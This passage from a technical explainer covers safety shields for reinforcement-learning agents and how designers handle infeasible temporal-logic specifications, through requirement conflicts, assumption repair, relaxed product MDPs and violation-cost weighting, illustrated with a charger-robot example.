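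From i, a budget of 0.3 lasts a little longer. "Start" uses 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is divided among the 80% of runs that reach s0, so each of those runs has a budget of $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ left. The table shows a robot that uses its budget on "short" as early as it can.

| State | Budget on arrival | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.3 | "start" |
| s0, first visit | 0.125 | "short", or "long" to save the budget |
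| s0, second visit | 0.028 | "short" with probability up to 0.28 |
| s0, after another "short" | 0 | "long" only |

On the second visit, always taking "short" is too risky, but the robot may take it with probability 0.28. A fixed list of allowed actions for each state can't represent any of this, because it has to allow "short" at s0 on every visit or on none.

The budget never falls below zero, never rises on average from one step to the next, and equals 1 in the pit. If it starts at 0.3, the agent therefore reaches the pit with probability at most 0.3. This bound holds however the agent chooses, even under the erratic policies of early training.

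This shield exists exactly when $m$ at the start is at most $p$, so the charger robot needs a budget of at least 0.2 from i. With exactly 0.2, it arrives at s0 with no budget left, and from then on the budget has the same effect as the absolute shield. In practice, the designer computes an upper bound on $m$ instead of its exact value. If the bound at i is 0.201 and the limit is 0.2, the construction fails even though a satisfying policy exists. The best reward under the shield is therefore shown to approach the true optimum as the bounds tighten only under the assumption that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$ (a Slater condition).

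Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six environments with between 81 and more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. They added the shield to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared the shielded agent with PPO alone and with two constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward in all four grid worlds. The constrained methods seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. Where the direct route ran through lava, the shielded agent learned noticeably more slowly than unshielded PPO, which walked into the lava.

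Only the shielded agent had a model of the safety dynamics, so the comparison shows how valuable such a model is, not that shielded agents learn better from the same information. "Safe" here means within the limit, which is 1% in the Pac-Man environment, so the ghost can still catch a safe agent in one episode out of a hundred.

### Shields built from samples

If the designer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, the shield should account for errors in them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a confidence interval for each transition probability and requires the budget condition to hold for the worst probabilities within those intervals. As with other tests based on samples, the designer must also know either which transitions are possible or a value of $p_{\min}$.

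Whether such a shield exists can depend on the amount of data. Suppose the designer knows the transition graph and limits the charger robot's risk from i to 0.25. If the robot falls in 20 of 100 tries of "start", the 95% interval for the probability of a fall is 0.13 to 0.29. The upper end exceeds the limit, so the shield doesn't exist yet. If the robot falls in 200 of 1,000 tries, the interval is 0.18 to 0.23 and the shield exists. A failed construction may therefore mean only that the designer needs more samples.

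A shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact is available sooner but can be badly wrong. In 20 tries of "short", there is a 12% chance that the robot never falls. If it never falls, the estimated risk is zero, so the shield subtracts nothing from the budget and allows "short" forever. The 95% interval for the same data extends to 0.17, and the robust shield subtracts 0.17 from the budget for each use.

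The 2026 experiments compared the two kinds of shield on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The point-estimate shield often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met that level whenever they existed. They earned less reward at first, but approached the reward of a shield that used the true model as samples accumulated. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, no robust shield existed when samples were small.

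Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. Fifteen episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as 18%, so the evidence for the robust shields comes mainly from the proof. The point-estimate shield's failures are more informative, because a true violation rate of 1% would rarely produce several violations in so few episodes.

The proof also covers a stronger version of the check for missing actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield realizable if, after any history the shield permits, the agent can continue in a way the shield also permits, whatever the environment does. The shield they construct is realizable whenever the worst-case risk at the start is within the limit.

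### When the agent can't see its state

Suppose a robot is at one of two junctions that look the same. One junction has a pit behind its left door, and the other has a pit behind its right door. Both junctions are in the winning region because a robot that knew which one it was at could take the safe door. But this robot can't tell which one it is at, so it can't safely take either door.

The shield of Carr and colleagues therefore tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in. It allows an action only if every set that might result is also winning. At the junctions, it blocks both doors but lets the robot read a sign first. To build the shield, the designer needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible. The shield is too strict if the model includes extra transitions into danger, and it may be unsafe if the model omits a real one.

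As in the feasibility test for POMDPs, the main difficulty is the number of sets of possible states. An 8 by 8 grid has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ of them, while a single 4 by 4 quarter has 65,535. Carr and colleagues divide the environment into smaller parts, include the states just across each border, and compute a shield for each part. They pass information between parts about where the agent might be when it crosses a border. They report shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based approaches could handle. They also report that shielded agents needed fewer training episodes than unshielded ones, especially when rewards were rare. The gain depends on whether the problem can be divided into parts. A robot that could be almost anywhere on the map still has a very large set of possible states.

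| Shield | What the designer must know | When the start is acceptable | The charger robot at i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | possible transitions | it is in the winning region | no shield |
| Limit per action | transition probabilities | some action meets the limit | a limit of 0.2 or more, which never blocks "short" |
| Risk budget | transition probabilities | the lowest risk is within the budget | a budget of 0.2 or more |
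| Robust | intervals, and either the graph or $p_{\min}$ | the worst-case lowest risk is within the budget | a budget of about 0.23 or more after 200 falls in 1,000 tries |
| Partial observation | possible transitions and observations | the set of possible starts is winning | no shield |

### Finding the conflicting requirements

When the test finds no satisfying policy, the designer first finds out which requirements conflict. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simulated quadrotor a task with four requirements. The quadrotor must never hit an obstacle (G ¬*obstacle*), and it must keep returning to three regions (G F *g1*, G F *g2* and G F *g3*). Obstacles surround *g2*.

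Dropping a requirement never makes a task harder, so the designer can isolate the conflict by elimination. They remove each requirement in turn and repeat the feasibility test, leaving the requirement out if the task is still infeasible and restoring it if the task becomes feasible. Suppose the model lets the quadrotor enter obstacle cells, so that only the formula forbids it. Removing G F *g1* and G F *g3* then leaves the task infeasible, but also removing either G F *g2* or G ¬*obstacle* makes it feasible, so those two requirements conflict. They form an unrealizable core, a set of requirements that no policy can meet together, although some policy could if the designer removed any one of them.

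A task can have several cores. If obstacles also surrounded *g3*, the elimination would find one conflict and leave the other for the next round. A core can also be a single requirement. With the long way closed, the charger robot can't satisfy G ¬*pit* even when that is the only requirement, because it can't avoid "short". Trading off requirements doesn't help there, so the designer has to look at the environment.

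The other common explanation is a counterstrategy, a plan that lets an opponent who controls the environment defeat every policy. In a random environment, the deletions in the graph test serve a similar purpose, because they show which possible outcome ruled out each state or action.

### Repairing the assumptions or the goals

A counterstrategy often shows that the specification lacks an assumption about the environment. Much of the work on repair uses a class of formulas called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaron Sa'ar introduced in 2006. Apart from rules for the initial state and for single steps, a GR(1) specification has the form

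$$(\mathsf{GF}\,a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,a_m) \rightarrow (\mathsf{GF}\,g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,g_n).$$

If the environment keeps making each $a_i$ true, the agent must keep reaching each goal $g_j$. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can win in time polynomial in the number of states. If it can't, a repair either adds assumptions about the environment or weakens the goals.

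In the game version of the charger example, the opponent wins against "long" by holding the robot at s1. The designer can add the assumption G F ¬*s1*, meaning that the robot does not stay at s1 forever. The robot then wins from s0 by always taking "long". The repair is harmless because the assumption holds with probability one in the real model, where "go" succeeds half the time.

An automated repair can work the same way: it derives a candidate assumption from the counterstrategy, adds it, and tests again. But it could just as easily propose that "short" never ends in the pit, an assumption that also makes the specification achievable but is false one time in ten. If the transition probabilities are known, the designer can compute how often each proposed assumption fails. Otherwise, someone who knows the site has to judge how often it fails.

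An agent may also be able to make the assumption false. Suppose the specification says that if the doorway is clear infinitely often, the robot must keep delivering parcels. A robot that parks in the doorway permanently makes the "if" part false, so it satisfies the formula without delivering anything. A good assumption concerns something the agent can't influence. The assumptions also have to be consistent, because if they contradict each other, every policy satisfies the specification.

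To change the goal, the designer might drop G F *g2* from the quadrotor's task or make it conditional. The conditional goal G F (*g2* ∨ *blocked*), where *blocked* is true when there is no way into the region, requires visits only while the region is accessible. The designer can also weaken an endless task by replacing it with a finite one. The next table lists the charger robot's options when the long way is closed.

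| Change | Best satisfaction probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Require only ten charges | 0.28 |
| Require only one charge | 0.72 |
| Reopen the long way | 0.8 |
| Reopen the long way and start at s0 | 1 |

The two changes to the environment have a larger effect than either change to the formula, although designers usually try to repair the formula first.

### Accepting the highest achievable probability

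Sometimes the task is right but the required probability is too high. For the charger robot at i, lowering the requirement from 0.9 to 0.8 makes it achievable. The designer can then enforce the lower requirement with a risk budget of 0.2, or slightly more if the computed bounds aren't exact.

Lowering the required probability of success is the most transparent concession because it makes the expected failure rate explicit. If the best achievable probability is zero, this doesn't help, and the designer needs a finite version of the task or a measure of partial success.

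### Minimising violation

For tasks with zero probability of success, Cai and colleagues developed the relaxed product MDP in 2021. In an ordinary product, the automaton reads the true label of each state. In the relaxed one, the agent chooses which label the automaton reads and pays for the difference. To move the automaton from $q$ to $q'$ in a state with true label $l$, it pays

$$\min_{l' \in X(q,q')} \; \text{number of propositions on which } l \text{ and } l' \text{ differ},$$

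where $X(q,q')$ is the set of labels that allow the move. If the states' labels are themselves random, the 2021 method also weights this cost by a label probability.

Suppose a robot must visit *g1*, *g2* and *g3* in that order, but obstacles surround *g2*. After visiting *g1*, the robot can falsely report that it is at *g2*, with a penalty of 1, and then go on to *g3*. In the charger example, a robot in the pit can report that it is not there, with a penalty of 1, or that it is at the charger, with a penalty of 2.

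Because the relaxed product allows false claims, it contains an accepting end component for every task. An accepting run satisfies the original task only if its total violation cost is zero, so acceptance alone does not show whether the original task can be satisfied.

The learner earns a reward $r$ for visits to accepting states and loses $\beta$ for each unit of violation cost, so its behaviour depends on the ratio between the two. For example, if the task is G F *a* ∧ G F *b*, *b* is out of reach, $r = 10$ and rewards are not discounted, each round earns 10 for a real visit to *a* and $10 - \beta$ for a false claim of *b*. If $\beta$ is below 10, each false claim has a positive net reward, and the robot can gain by claiming both regions without moving. If $\beta$ is above 20, a whole round loses more than it earns, so the robot does better by doing nothing. The designer wants real visits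 to *a* and a false claim only for *b*, and this behaviour scores best only when $\beta$ is between 10 and 20.

The 2021 experiments used a simulated workspace of 25 cells, 10 metres on a side. A robot had to keep visiting three bases without entering an obstacle, and each move succeeded with probability 0.9. Q-learning ran for 100,000 episodes with $r = 10$. In the first case, the task was feasible and $\beta$ was 8. The learned policy completed the task, and the method also worked on grids of up to 1,600 cells. In a harder case, with $\beta = 5$, the robot also had to stop at a supply station between bases, and one base lay behind cells that sometimes contained an obstacle. The robot visited that base when the obstacles were unlikely and skipped it when they were likely.

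Cai and colleagues present this as sensible behaviour, which it may be for a delivery robot. But the formula includes G ¬*obstacle*, and the robot chooses to violate it in the low-risk case. The published evidence is mainly reward curves and 50-step sample trajectories, which don't show how often the robot would hit an obstacle.

The 2022 paper by Cai, Mann and colleagues points out that a learner balancing two objectives gives no guarantee of minimum violation. It therefore gives the choice to a path planner and uses learning only for control:

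1. Search the map for a path with the lowest violation cost, using distance to decide between equal costs.
2. Cut the path wherever the automaton changes state. Each piece then has one region to reach and obstacles to avoid.
3. Train a separate network for each piece, with a small reward whenever the vehicle gets closer to the region than before, a large one on arrival, and a penalty for a collision.
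4. Run the pieces in order, and repeat the last group forever if the task is endless.

The large reward must make reaching the region worth more than collecting the small rewards along the way. If a piece has 20 waypoints, the discount is 0.99 and the region may be 500 steps away, the large reward must be at least 28 times the small one under the paper's bound.

Cai, Mann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a quadrotor, both with an enclosed region, and report better learning curves than their baselines. One earlier approach, which tries to visit as many accepting sets as possible, fails on a task like "*g1*, then *g2*, then *g3*" because the automaton's only accepting set is at the end and the robot can't reach it. They also drew 12 random goal regions 50 times in each environment. An earlier method that assumes the task is feasible found no plan when obstacles enclosed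 a goal, while the new method always found one.

The perfect success rate mostly shows that the planner works, since a relaxed task always has some plan. It doesn't measure how often the trained vehicles followed their plans without a collision. The guarantee of minimum violation also assumes that every network completes its piece from any starting speed. The planner uses only the map and has no model of how the vehicle moves.

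### Who decides which requirement gives way

The violation cost counts every proposition equally. Suppose a wall one cell thick encloses three regions that a robot must keep visiting. Treating all three as visited when they weren't adds 3 to the violation cost per round, while driving through the wall and back adds 2. If the model lets the robot enter wall cells, the policy with the least violation therefore makes the robot collide with the wall twice per round. The planner from 2022 rules this out by searching only collision-free space, but the relaxed product from 2021 doesn't.

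Weights can penalize a collision more than a missed visit, but whoever chooses them also decides how many collisions a visit is worth. An engineer who adjusts $\beta$ until training converges makes this decision unintentionally. In the 2021 experiments, a visit earned a reward of 10 and the penalty for violating one proposition was at most 8 or 5, so a robot that hit an obstacle on every trip could still finish with a positive total reward.

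Whoever is accountable for any harm, such as the site operator, should make the decision before training, within legal limits and after consulting the people the robot could injure. The engineer should present the conflicting requirements and the probability that each alternative offers, as in the table of options for the charger robot, and not make the decision for them by choosing a reward weight.

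A single score can hide failures even from a careful operator. Suppose the charger robot starts at s0 with the long way open. It earns 10 for each charge and loses 5 for each fall, and the simulator returns it to s0 after either one. Always taking "short" earns an average of 8.5 per trip, out of a possible 10. Because those trips are quick, it earns about 4.5 per step, compared with 2.5 for "long". Measured by reward per step, "short" looks almost twice as good as "long", even though only "short" leads to falls.

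Cai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that their combined objective might cause a safety issue. They recommend dividing the task into a hard part, which the agent must always satisfy, and a soft part, which it may satisfy incompletely. Each part has its own automaton. The hard part goes into an ordinary product and only the soft part into a relaxed one, so the relaxation doesn't apply to safety rules.

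The hard part then needs its own feasibility test, and the operator should see the hard part's violation rate separately from the reward. If the long way is closed and the robot can wait at s0, the hard rule G ¬*pit* is feasible from s0, and a shield for it blocks "short". The robot then waits forever and records no falls and no charges. The operator can see at once that the robot is safe but won't charge until the long way reopens.
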